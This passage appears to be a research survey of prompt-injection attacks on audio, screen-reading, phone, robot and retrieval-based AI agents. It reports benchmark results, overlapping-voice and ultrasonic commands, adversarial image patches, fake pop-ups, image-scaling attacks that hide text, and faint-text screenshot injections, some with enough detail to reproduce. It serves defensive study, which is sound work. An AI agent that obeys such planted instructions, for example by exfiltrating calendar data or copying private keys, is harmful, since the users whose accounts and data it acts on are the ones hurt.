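Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested five audio-language models with plain sounds and speech, without any optimisation. They used four kinds of attack:

- An interference attack adds a stray noise. With a toilet flush in the recording, a model placed an office conversation in a bathroom.
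- An instruction attack adds a spoken question that competes with the user's typed one.
- A context attack adds a biased remark, for example that women lack aptitude for engineering, before the model judges whether a speaker is a competent engineer.
- A judgment attack interferes with scoring. The user asks the model to rate the emotion or sound quality of a clip, and an added voice claims that the clip is the standard for the top score.

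Only the instruction attack and perhaps the judgment attack are prompt injection in the strict sense. The other two supply false evidence, like the note on the apple in the experiments with CLIP.

The table shows results from tests without any protective instructions. Higher scores mean more resistance. The first two columns show the share of attacks that failed, and the others are indices with a maximum of 1.

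| Model | Stray noise | Spoken question | Biased remark | False standard, emotion | False standard, sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 26% | 3% | 0.99 | not given | 0.33 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 32% | 92% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Salmonn-7B | 64% | 48% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 19% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

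No model did well on every test. GPT-4o-audio barely changed its answers after a biased remark, but it resisted only 3 per cent of spoken questions. Qwen-Omni-Turbo had almost the opposite results. So a single test of this sort could make nearly any of these models look safe or unsafe.

The indices measure how much a model's answers change, which is only part of robustness. The index for judgment attacks compares the average score for poor clips with the injected voice, $\mu_w$, to the average without it, $\mu_{wo}$. If the two are equal, the index is 1, the best possible value. A model that gave every clip the same score would also get 1, so Salmonn's 0.97 and 0.99 may reflect either real resistance or an inability to do the task. The text of the study describes Phi-4-multimodal as the most resistant model on emotion judgments, but it has the lowest value in the table, possibly because the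 text and the table come from different versions of the test.

Hou and colleagues report that models better at following instructions tended to resist injection less, most clearly when the attack was a spoken question. Models that did better on AdvBench, the standard set of harmful requests, tended to resist more. Both trends are based on five models, so one unusual model could reverse either. The second trend also doesn't fit well with GPT-4o's results on images, where it refused harmful requests well but resisted injection badly.

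Louder injected speech usually did more harm, and faster speech did less. The more effective position for the injected clip varied with the model and the attack. Telling the models in advance to ignore competing instructions raised Salmonn's resistance to spoken questions from 48 to 75 per cent, but GPT-4o-audio's only from 3 to 5 per cent.

### Talking over the user

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, published in July, studied an attacker whose command overlaps the user's own speech. Their attacker is somewhere near the device, knows nothing about the model's parameters or system instructions, and can only make sounds. If $x_b$ is the user's speech and $x_{adv}$ the disguised command, the model receives

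$$y(t) = x_b(t) + \lambda \cdot \text{Boost}\big(x_{adv}(t)\big)$$

where Boost evens out the command's loudness and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The researchers also sped up the command where necessary to fit it into the short time in which the user is speaking. They could afford to make a disguised command fairly loud because a listener would have trouble understanding it anyway.

A spoken command works only if the model both detects it and follows it over the user's request. Liu and colleagues therefore began each command with one of six phrases, such as a mock system alert. An announcement that the previous task was finished worked best, with a success rate of 61 per cent across the models and disguises. A phrase that imitated the end of the model's private reasoning worked least well, at 20 per cent. Ye and colleagues had found imitation of reasoning very effective in text, but they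 copied a model's style at length, which is a much stronger imitation than a single spoken phrase.

The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark has 2,160 samples covering eight settings, including smart homes, banking and navigation. It disguises spoken commands with ten methods in three families. Two methods, DolphinAttack and another high-frequency method, make the command inaudible. Five leave it audible but distort it, using pulses, a noise-like texture, whispering, and two ways of rearranging its frequencies. The last three use fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language, so that the user may hear a voice without understanding it.

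Liu and colleagues tested 11 models. The average attack success rate was 49.37 per cent.

| Disguise | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 92.0% | 64.5% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 91.0% | 40.5% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% | 63.0% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 86.5% | 43.5% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% | 25.0% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 74.0% | 9.5% |
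| Fast speech | 42.3% | 78.5% | 16.0% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 66.0% | 4.0% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 26.0% | 1.5% |
| Whispering | 5.8% | 16.0% | 2.0% |

The attacks also reduced the share of users' requests that the models completed, from an average of 76 per cent without an attack to 25 per cent with one. Whispering almost never took over a model, but it still reduced completion to 23 per cent, so stopping an assistant from working is much easier than taking it over.

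In other trials a model carried out both the attacker's request and the user's. With the high-frequency method, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5 per cent of trials and completed the user's request in 51 per cent. These rates total 137.5 per cent, so it must have done both in at least 37.5 per cent of trials. Users are least likely to notice an attack when the assistant also does what they asked.

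### The capability paradox

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro, at an average rate of 69.10 per cent, and least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 26.95 per cent. Flash-Lite was also the worst at ordinary work, completing only 42 per cent of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues call this a capability paradox, in which a more capable model can be easier to hijack and a weak one can look safe because it fails to understand or carry out the attacker's command.

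| Model | Attack success | User's request completed, no attack | User's request completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 56.4% | 79.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 55.6% | 82.0% | 26.3% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 53.1% | 87.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 65.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 49.6% | 83.0% | 29.3% |
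| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1% | 93.5% | 34.6% |
| MiMo-Audio | 44.3% | 66.5% | 12.7% |
| MiniCPM-o | 32.9% | 61.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% | 10.1% |

Across the 11 models, the correlation between the first two columns is about 0.79, and about 0.63 without Flash-Lite. Results for the individual disguises support the idea that poor speech recognition protects a model. Gemini 3 Pro followed 90.5 per cent of the undistorted foreign-language commands, and Flash-Lite followed 63 per cent. The gap was much wider for some of the distorted commands. With scrambled frequencies, for instance, Gemini 3 Pro followed 66 per cent and Flash-Lite 4 per cent. Better speech recognition would presumably remove much of that protection, as larger letters did in the experiments on text in images.

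Hearing alone can't explain the results, though. Flash-Lite obeyed 64.5 per cent of the DolphinAttack commands but completed 42 per cent of users' requests in clean audio. The attackers' commands may have been simpler or scored more leniently.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an exception. It completed 93.5 per cent of ordinary requests, the highest share of any model, but attacks on it succeeded only 45.1 per cent of the time, which is below average. Gemini 3 Pro was about equally capable but followed the attacker about one and a half times as often. A capable model therefore doesn't have to be as easy to hijack as Gemini 3 Pro, though it isn't clear from the experiment why the two differ. Comparisons of models are more useful if they report the attack success rate alongside the completion rate without an attack.

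### Doubts about the benchmark

DolphinAttack's ultrasonic samples had the best average result of the ten methods, which is puzzling. The attack works because a physical microphone distorts the sound, but a digital file sent to a system does not pass through a microphone. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, which is 8 kHz at the 16,000 samples per second common in speech systems. Properly converting a file to that rate would therefore remove a command above 20 kHz.

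Liu and colleagues don't give the sampling rate or say whether they converted the ultrasonic commands back to normal pitch, either with software or by recording them through a microphone, before sending them to the models. If they did, the 81.6 per cent measures how often a model obeys a fairly clear second voice talking over the user, not how often ultrasound gets the command through a particular device's microphone. Leaving out the two inaudible methods lowers the overall average from 49 to 43 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 69 to 64, so the general finding doesn't depend on them.

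The scoring is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues used another language model, Qwen-Max, to help judge whether each agent had followed the attacker. They acknowledge that it may be biased but don't report how often people agreed with it. Hou and colleagues did check a sample of 100 answers per task against human judgments and found agreement above 80 per cent for the first two kinds of attack. Gemini 3 Pro helped write the pairs of commands on which it was then tested. Commands phrased in its own style may have been easier for it to understand, which could have raised both its attack rate and its completion rate.

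The agents' tools were simulated, so an attack counted as a success if the model tried to call the right function. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a real product would carry out the action. Some of the functions are also unrealistic. In one example, an agent calls a media tool for corrupting files, which no ordinary photo app would provide. Real software might also ask for a password before a bank transfer. The more believable examples, such as switching off a burglar alarm or forwarding text messages, give a better idea of the risk.

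### Tests through the air

Liu and colleagues also played the attacks through loudspeakers to a device's microphone. With the source half a metre away and directly in front, the average success rate was 69 per cent. It fell to 28 per cent when the source was at a right angle to the device. Greater distance weakened the attacks too, especially the inaudible ones. Attacks using fast speech, dialects and foreign languages remained comparatively effective. A small additional test tried foreign-language commands on three unnamed models at four distances from two to five metres, and the commands succeeded in 10 of the 12 combinations. One model failed at three metres but succeeded at four and five, so chance evidently affected these results.

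The attacker doesn't seem to need precise timing. In an analysis of 22,000 trials from the benchmark, the attacks worked about as well or better when the command covered more of the user's speech. But greater overlap also made the attack more obvious, because the assistant often failed to do what the user wanted. When the command covered more than three-quarters of the user's speech, the completion rate for the user's task often fell below 20 per cent.

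The test with human listeners used 20 volunteers aged 20 to 40 from the researchers' own laboratory. Each volunteer asked a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in voice agent, to check the weather and plan a route. Meanwhile, nearby equipment played hidden commands at times the volunteers didn't know. Each volunteer took part in ten trials for each family of disguises, giving 600 judgments.

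The inaudible commands succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed anything. This is better evidence for the ultrasonic attack than the benchmark figure, because a real microphone had to recover the command. It also suggests that at least one recent phone still has the weakness that Zhang and colleagues described in 2017. The distorted commands often worked, but people noticed the noise. When the commands were in dialects or foreign languages, people tended to hear a voice without understanding the command, though a volunteer who spoke the language would have understood it.

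Liu and colleagues note that twenty people from one laboratory can't represent the public. The ultrasonic equipment, a signal generator with an amplifier and a special speaker, would also be conspicuous on a café table. Zhang and colleagues had built a portable version from a phone and less than three dollars' worth of extra parts, but it reached only 27 centimetres.

In a separate demonstration on the same kind of phone, a hidden command made the assistant turn on location sharing in a map app and text the link to the attacker. Liu and colleagues don't say how many attempts this took, and they describe the office as noisy in the text but quiet in the figure. They also built a defence, CADV, which separates overlapping voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. Before publishing, they reported the attacks to the teams behind Doubao and Qwen, but don't say that either team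 has confirmed or fixed the problem.

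## Benchmarks of agents that act on screenshots and camera images

A computer-use agent is a model that reads screenshots and operates a computer by clicking and typing. If it follows an instruction planted on a web page, it can submit a form or delete a folder before anyone reads its output. Tests of these agents can therefore check what happened to the computer as well as what the model wrote.

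### The loop of a computer-use agent

The software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of recent steps. The model replies in text, often with some reasoning and a proposed action. A parser, a program that looks for commands in a fixed format, extracts the action and discards the rest. The software then performs the action and repeats the process with a new screenshot.

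Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack* (by a different group from the tests of overlapping voices), break one turn of this loop into three steps:

$$r_t = M(s_t, u, h_t) \qquad x_t = P(r_t) \qquad c_{t+1} = T(c_t, x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the screenshot, $u$ the user's task and $h_t$ the record of earlier steps. The model $M$ turns these into a reply $r_t$, and the parser $P$ turns the reply into an action $x_t$. The function $T$ gives $c_{t+1}$, the state of the computer after the action. Anyone who controls part of a web page on the screen can change what appears in $s_t$.

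*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of agent. The first sees only the screenshot and replies with the coordinates of a click. The second, called a browser-use agent, also gets a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and form fields, and can reply with a number from the list.

A web page combines material from many people, including the site's owner, its advertisers and strangers who post comments or product photos. The browser loads these separately, but a screenshot merges them into one grid of pixels with no record of who supplied which part. An advertiser's copy of a bank's warning can match the real one pixel for pixel. The agent therefore has to treat every pixel as untrusted, including those that look like part of the browser or the operating system. The screenshot also leaves out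 some things a careful person could check, such as the address a button links to.

Phones give an attacker less freedom because Android keeps apps from altering each other's screens without permission. But an attacker can still write an email, message or social media post that the agent will read, or show a fake dialog inside their own app (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MobileProbe*).

### One attack over three turns

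In one run that Liu and colleagues recorded, the agent's task was to install tmux, a tool for managing several command-line sessions at once. The agent visited a technical web page where the researchers had placed an image with an adversarial perturbation computed to make the model produce a particular command.

In the first turn, the model received a screenshot that included the image. It replied with the keyboard shortcut that opens a terminal (a window for typed commands), and the software pressed the keys. In the second turn, the model typed the attacker's command, which copied a file into a folder the attacker had chosen. In the third turn, the agent went back to installing tmux.

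A user who checked only whether the agent had installed tmux would not notice anything wrong. The first turn would not have looked suspicious either, since installing tmux requires a terminal. In this test the copied file stayed on the same computer, so a real attacker would have needed another step to retrieve it.

### Words, actions and consequences

An attack success rate can refer to how often an agent notices a planted instruction, begins to follow it, or completes the attacker's task. Noticing is the hardest to measure, because an agent that reads an instruction and ignores it can leave the same record as one that never read it. The other two are easier to separate. Liu and colleagues did so by checking whether the model wrote the attacker's command, whether the parser accepted it as the intended action, and whether the computer changed as the attacker wanted.

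They combined 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two web pages and four ordinary tasks, and ran the resulting 120 cases once on each of five open models. The attacker had access to the model's parameters and controlled a 700-by-500-pixel area of the page. Aichberger and colleagues had studied such malicious image patches in 2025, also on agents that operate a computer.

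| Model | Wrote the command | Parser accepted the action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS appears to be the most vulnerable model in the first column and the safest in the last, where it scored zero. It wrote the attacker's command every time, but in live runs it often clicked in the wrong place or repeated itself. These errors would also make it a poor assistant, so the zero is little evidence of good security.

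The parser probably doesn't explain some of the drop between the first two columns. Liu and colleagues describe the first measure as an offline test, while the other two come from live web pages, where the browser's rendering and compression can disturb the perturbation. The image was also very sensitive to position. In a separate check, it worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position the researchers had computed it for, but in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. However, all four ordinary tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which made the attack easier.

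### Images that survive a change of position

An attacker can reduce the problem of changing positions by preparing for it. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) let the attacker control one picture on a page of similar items, such as a product photo in a shop. The agent chooses an item by its label, and the labels change as the site reorders its listings, so the attacker's product may be item 3 on one visit and item 7 on the next.

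The researchers optimised the picture over many rearranged copies of the page, updating the target output each time to match the item's current label. They also traced how the agent's software parses the model's reply and optimised only for the part that the parser keeps, which shortened the target by 87 per cent on average.

The attack made SeeAct, an agent that browses real websites, click the attacker's item at 90.0 per cent of the decision points. The agent completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9 per cent of the tasks. Most of the failures came from pages that didn't load, blocking pop-ups or login requests.

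The shopping attack's success rate fell by only about three percentage points between the click and the outcome, while AgentHijack's fell by more than 60 between the model's written output and an actual change to the computer. The difference in the attacker's goal may explain much of this. The shopping agent was going to buy an item anyway, so after one wrong choice, its normal behaviour served the attacker. A terminal command that copies a private key is not part of the user's task, and the agent can return to that task at several points before the command runs.

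These rates are for a strong attacker, with full access to the agent's code and to models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which are old by 2026 standards. Han and colleagues measured them on page arrangements they had already used in the optimisation. They kept only tasks that the agent completed without an attack, which makes the effect of the picture clear but gives little evidence about agents that often fail.

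### The first benchmarks

Researchers began measuring attacks on multimodal web agents in 2024, and the early benchmarks differ mainly in their criteria for success. Wu and colleagues (2024) altered one image on a page in VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites. A separate model captioned each image for the agent, and they optimised the altered image so that its caption would contain the attacker's instruction.

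Han and colleagues adapted this attack to their own tasks and counted only the clicks that the browser made. It succeeded 8.9 to 15.6 per cent of the time. This shows that a corrupted caption need not produce the wrong click, but it isn't a fair verdict on the original work, because the adaptation was a rival team's and two of the four agents tested had no captioning model to attack.

In another 2024 study, Zhang, Yu and Yang added pop-ups to screenshots with a direct instruction to click. The attack needed no optimisation. They counted a click as success and did not track what happened afterwards. Jin and colleagues cite the study as evidence that conspicuous pop-ups can work even when the system instructions warn the agent about them.

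VPI-Bench (2025) placed openly worded harmful instructions in pop-ups, emails and chat messages, and used language models to judge whether the agent had carried them out. WebInject (2025) used access to the model's parameters to alter the pixels of the whole rendered page. Altering the whole page is feasible for an attacker who owns the website, but not for one who can only buy an advertisement on it.

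Instructions that openly state what the attacker wants are also easier to catch. When Zhang and colleagues tested several recent defences against VPI-Bench's pop-ups, some cut the attack success rate to nearly zero. The same defences did much worse against pop-ups that didn't reveal the attacker's goal.

### Pop-ups that look like ordinary notices

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark built around pop-ups that imitate routine notices, such as requests to sign in again or allow notifications. The visible text never mentions the harmful goal, and only the page's code shows where the button leads.

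The test pages imitate ten real websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC. The agent has an ordinary task on each, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. Each site is tested with six pop-ups, and each pop-up can lead to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page that asks for permission, which makes 180 combinations. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination three times with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and recorded how far the agent went.

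| Type of agent | Reached the attacker's page | Interacted with it | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-use | 100.0% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
| Screenshot only | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |

The last column includes downloads, which is why the browser-use agent seems to complete more attacks than it begins. Downloads take a single click and never open an attacker's page, so they don't count towards the first two columns. The agent downloaded the file in all 180 of those runs. Without the downloads, it completed about 302 of 360 attacks, or 84 per cent. It interacted with the attacker's page in almost exactly the same share of runs, so it nearly always finished an attack once it had started on the page.

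Zhang and colleagues then tried the attack on two models from 2026, Google's Gemma 4 12B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, using pages they had adjusted to get past various defences with Qwen3-VL. Averaged over the defences, the browser-use version of the attack succeeded 84.1 per cent of the time on Gemma and 94.7 per cent on Muse. On agents that saw only the screenshot, the rates were 92.2 and 83.9 per cent. They had selected pages that already worked on Qwen3-VL, so an attacker starting afresh would probably do somewhat worse. Still, these readable pop-ups carried over to unrelated models far better than most of the adversarial perturbations in earlier experiments.

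When shown the pop-up that offers a browser extension, Muse usually pressed a key instead of clicking the button. It may have been trying to dismiss the pop-up, or it may have misjudged how to operate it. The benchmark scores both cases as a failed attack, so it would help to know whether the agent noticed anything suspicious.

The sign-in test also sets a low bar for a successful attack, because it counts any text the agent types on the fake page, even a made-up username that would do the user no harm. Because the notices look genuine, many people would click on them too. The attack resembles phishing as much as it resembles the injected commands of earlier studies. An agent that refused every notice of this kind would be unable to use many real websites that require it to sign in or pass a security check.

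### Finishing the task with the wrong choice

An attacker who sells something may not want to interrupt the user's task. In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested whether text or images in a listing could steer a phone agent towards one option while it shopped, ordered food or planned a trip. They used seven commercial apps and three simulated ones. They also ran a clean copy of every screen with an injection, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose the attacker's option on the altered screen but not on the clean one.

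In one setup, AppAgent, an agent running on the open model Qwen2.5-VL, chose an option in only 42.0 per cent of trials without an attack. With the strongest injection in the listing's title, it chose one in 72.4 per cent, and the attack succeeded in 45.8 per cent. Judged only by how often it finished, the agent would appear to perform better under attack.

The share of acceptable choices also rose, from 28.4 to 46.9 per cent. For some requests any option would do, so the attacker's option counted as acceptable. The agent also spent less time searching, filtering and scrolling under attack, and trials that would otherwise have ended without a choice now ended with the attacker's option.

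That pattern didn't hold for Qwen3-VL in a different agent, Mobile-Agent-V3, where the same injection raised completion from 54.1 to 71.6 per cent but lowered the share of acceptable choices from 44.9 to 39.6 per cent. The attack succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time. A few of these successes may be due to chance, since an agent's choices vary between runs even on identical screens.

For ethical reasons, Hu and colleagues edited saved screenshots of the moment of choice instead of publishing manipulated listings in the commercial apps. In these tests, "completion" means only that the agent picked something. A real shop might remove a manipulated listing or rank it so low that the agent never sees it.

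### Signs in front of a camera

A robot, drone or car that uses a vision-language model to plan its movements can run the same loop, with camera frames instead of screenshots and motor commands instead of clicks. Anyone who can put up a sign along its route can add text to its input, without an account or any access to the machine.

Such a model would probably read the words, since handwritten labels in photographs misled vision-language models in the SCAM benchmark. But SCAM consists of still photographs, and its labels are false information about an object, not commands to go somewhere.

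A simulated test can check whether an instruction written on a sign changes the command that the model sends to the motors, and can repeat this thousands of times without crashing a real vehicle. However, it can easily miss whether the sign is legible from a moving vehicle, at an angle or in glare, which requires a physical trial to establish. A success rate measured in a simulator should therefore not be treated as the success rate on real streets.

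Readable text on a sign is probably a bigger danger to robots than an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation in AgentHijack stopped working when it was moved to another part of a flat screen, and a sign's position, size and angle change from one camera frame to the next. Large letters stay readable despite these changes. An attacker could optimise a perturbation over many viewpoints, as Han and colleagues did over many page layouts, but would still need a model similar enough to the robot's own to compute it.

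### Systems that search a collection of images

Some assistants look up pictures in a private collection before they answer, for example to find a scan similar to the one a doctor has uploaded. An encoder turns every stored picture into a vector in advance. When a query picture $I_q$ arrives, the system retrieves the $k$ stored pictures $I_i$ with the highest similarity

$$\cos\big(\phi(I_q), \phi(I_i)\big)$$

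where $\phi$ is the encoder. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system then passes the retrieved pictures to a model along with the query.

Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, used prompt injection to copy pictures out of collections that a system retrieves from. In their experiments, the user is the attacker and the collection's owner is the victim. The user uploads a picture containing a faint written instruction to reproduce whatever the system has retrieved, and types a harmless request with it. This is direct prompt injection, with the instruction in the query picture rather than a retrieved one.

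To reach new parts of the collection, the attack blends one of the attacker's pictures with one the system has already returned. The blend's vector tends to fall between those of the two originals, so the search returns something near that point. The attack then uses that starting picture more often if the result is new and less often if it is a duplicate.

With 2,500 queries, the attack reached between 1.1 and 1.3 per cent of a collection of 79,793 radiology images, and between 8.8 and 9.9 per cent of a collection of 10,537 scanned documents. Without the blending and feedback, it reached about a fifth to a quarter as many. The written instruction worked as reliably in the picture as in the typed request. Not every retrieved picture came out as a recognisable copy, and the number that did depends heavily on the similarity test. Under the most lenient test, one to two in ten unrelated pairs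 also counted as matches.

Jica and colleagues describe how a third party could use the same trick by planting a prepared picture where an innocent user would find and upload it. They didn't test this. The attacker would lose the feedback that guides the search, and the copied picture would appear on the user's screen, so the attacker would also need a way to retrieve the copy.

Planting a picture in the collection itself would be a more typical indirect injection. The search would also have to retrieve the picture before the model could follow its instructions, and the experiments by Jica and colleagues don't measure either step. They do suggest that a model given several pictures at once will act on writing in one of them, and that pictures can be built to end up in a chosen part of the collection.

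### What sandboxes overstate and what they miss

The highest attack success rates come from small open models with little software around them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which commercial models did better. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them commercial. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

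Only 8 of the competition's 41 scenarios involved screenshots, so these rates mostly describe attacks through text. They also can't be compared directly with the 90 per cent rates on web agents, because the competition counted every attempt, including early failures by beginners, while the web benchmarks mostly tested attacks that researchers had already refined. An attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, so some attacks counted as failures even though the agent obeyed them.

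In other ways the competition favored the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen. The benchmarks with perturbations favor attackers even more, because they provide the agent's parameters, which a criminal rarely has.

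Test environments can also leave out ordinary safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement. A browser may block a known phishing site, a password manager may leave a form blank at an unfamiliar address, and a bank may ask for confirmation on another device. Any of these could stop an attack that a benchmark would record as complete.

The same benchmarks can understate the risk when the agent never meets the attack. Most tests for phones plant the injection at a fixed step of a fixed task. As Jin and colleagues note, two agents may take different routes through the same task, and one that never opens the altered page gets a score of safe. The measured rate is really a product:

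$$\text{measured rate} = P(\text{agent reaches the injection}) \times P(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{agent reaches it})$$

If an agent reaches the page containing the injection in half of its runs and obeys in 60 per cent of those, the benchmark reports an attack success rate of 30 per cent. An agent that always reaches the page and obeys 40 per cent of the time looks worse, though it is more likely to resist an injection it encounters. Jin and colleagues address this by tracking where each agent goes and placing the injection on its route. Their method had higher success rates than fixed, human-written attacks on all three kinds of agent they tested.

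Many benchmarks also stop too early to show what happens after an agent's first mistake. *MIRAGE* (2026), a set of attacks on phone agents in ten apps, found all five agents it tested vulnerable but measured only the first wrong action. An agent might correct itself on the next screen, or the mistake might grow. This matters more in long tasks, because the agent sees many more pages written by strangers and carries a record of its earlier steps, including any it took for the attacker, into each new turn.

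## Demonstrations on released products and reports of real use

An attack on a released product shows what could happen to an ordinary user better than a benchmark does, because the attack also has to get past any safeguards the developer added. Researchers usually report one working example of such an attack, without a success rate. An early case was Goodside's 2023 attack on GPT-4V, which used off-white text in an image. Later tests on commercial voice agents and on the Doubao phone used sound.

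A demonstration shows that an attack worked at least once in a setup the researcher chose. If the product shipped in that setup, the flaw could have harmed users, and the researcher will normally tell the company before publishing. An incident is a case in which an attack harmed real users, though security companies and journalists often use the word more loosely.

### Text that appears when software shrinks a picture

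In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described pictures that look harmless at full size but contain an instruction once the assistant's software shrinks them (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*).

Suppose the software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height, replacing each block of 4 by 4 pixels with a single pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. In the block below, the attacker has made one pixel black, and the other 15 are light grey, with a brightness of 200 out of 255.

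$$\begin{pmatrix} 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 \\ 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 \\ 200 & 200 & 0 & 200 \\ 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 \end{pmatrix} \longrightarrow 0$$

If the software copies that pixel, the model receives black. A person looking at the full-size picture sees a grey area with a tiny speck. The area's average brightness is 187.5, not much darker than before. The attacker does this only in the blocks where the letters should go, so the small copy contains black writing on grey.

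A 1,344-by-1,344 image has about 1.8 million pixels, but only 112,896 of them, one in 16, affect the 336-by-336 copy that a model like LLaVA receives. Greater reductions make the attack easier to hide. If software shrinks a phone photo from 4,032 pixels wide to 336, only one pixel in 144 affects the result.

Software that averaged all 16 pixels would produce 187.5, and the letters would stay faint. Many services use methods between copying one pixel and averaging them all. Bicubic interpolation, for example, combines the 16 pixels around a point but weights them unequally. In one common version, if the point is in the middle of the 16, the four central pixels each have a weight of about 0.32, and the other 12 have weights between -0.04 and 0.04. Brightening only the central four by 10 steps therefore raises the result by almost 13. The attacker starts from the small picture they want and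 calculates which changes to the large one will produce it. Trail of Bits hid these changes in the dark areas of photos.

The attacker has to know how a service shrinks images, since software libraries implement the same method differently and some smooth the image first. Trail of Bits worked out how each product does it using test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which different methods distort differently. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or an attack that transfers from another model, because the shrunken image contains ordinary readable text.

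Researchers had studied image scaling for years before anyone used it on chat assistants, using it to make older vision systems misclassify pictures and to slip corrupted examples into training data. The Open Source For You article *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts* traces the new attack to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig, a German university, and Trail of Bits refers its readers to work by Quiring and colleagues for the theory. The older vision systems accepted only one size of image. Many newer models accept a range of sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large files.

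The most serious demonstration was on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Trail of Bits connected it to Zapier, a service that lets an assistant operate other apps. The default configuration for this connection approved every tool call without asking the user. In a video, the user uploads a picture, and the assistant emails data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user could not see the version of the picture that the model received.

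Trail of Bits reports that the image-scaling attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and the agent service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original image, which could falsely reassure a user who checked it.

These attacks worked on products as people used them, though Trail of Bits does not report the number of attempts for any of them. The calendar theft also depended on the automatic approval. If the assistant had asked before sending the email, the user would have had a chance to stop it. On the other products, Trail of Bits showed that the hidden text reached the model and affected it, but did not demonstrate data theft.

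Trail of Bits lists this work among its disclosures and names Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark as affected, but doesn't report a fix or a response from Google or Genspark. It recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least show users the image the model will receive. Switching to a different shrinking method would be a weaker fix, because attackers can adapt to several methods.

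The same weakness could in principle affect sound. If software converts a recording from 48,000 samples per second to 16,000 by keeping every third sample, a 20 kHz tone, which most adults can't hear, becomes an easily audible 4 kHz tone. Good conversion software prevents this by filtering out the high frequencies first. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe 2025 talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* lists audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that attackers could use, but the attacks on products that it mentions all used images.

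### Faint text in a browser screenshot

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In October 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant would follow instructions that a person could barely see in the screenshot. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

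In one demonstration, an image on a web page contained light blue text on a yellow background. People find this hard to read, but software can detect the small difference in colour. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, the assistant treated the text as a command and used the browser's tools to carry it out.

Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet ran OCR on the screenshot and passed the extracted words to the language model with the user's question, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. The fix depends on whether they are right. If they are, Perplexity could check the extracted words before the model received them, just as it could check the text of a web page. There would be no such text to check if the model read the pixels directly.

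An assistant in a browser can do more damage than most assistants because it acts through accounts the user has already signed in to. The same-origin policy in browsers normally keeps one website from reading another's data. Chaikin and Sahib point out that the policy gives no protection here, since the assistant opens the other site with the user's own permissions. An instruction in a Reddit comment could therefore lead to actions in the user's email or bank account.

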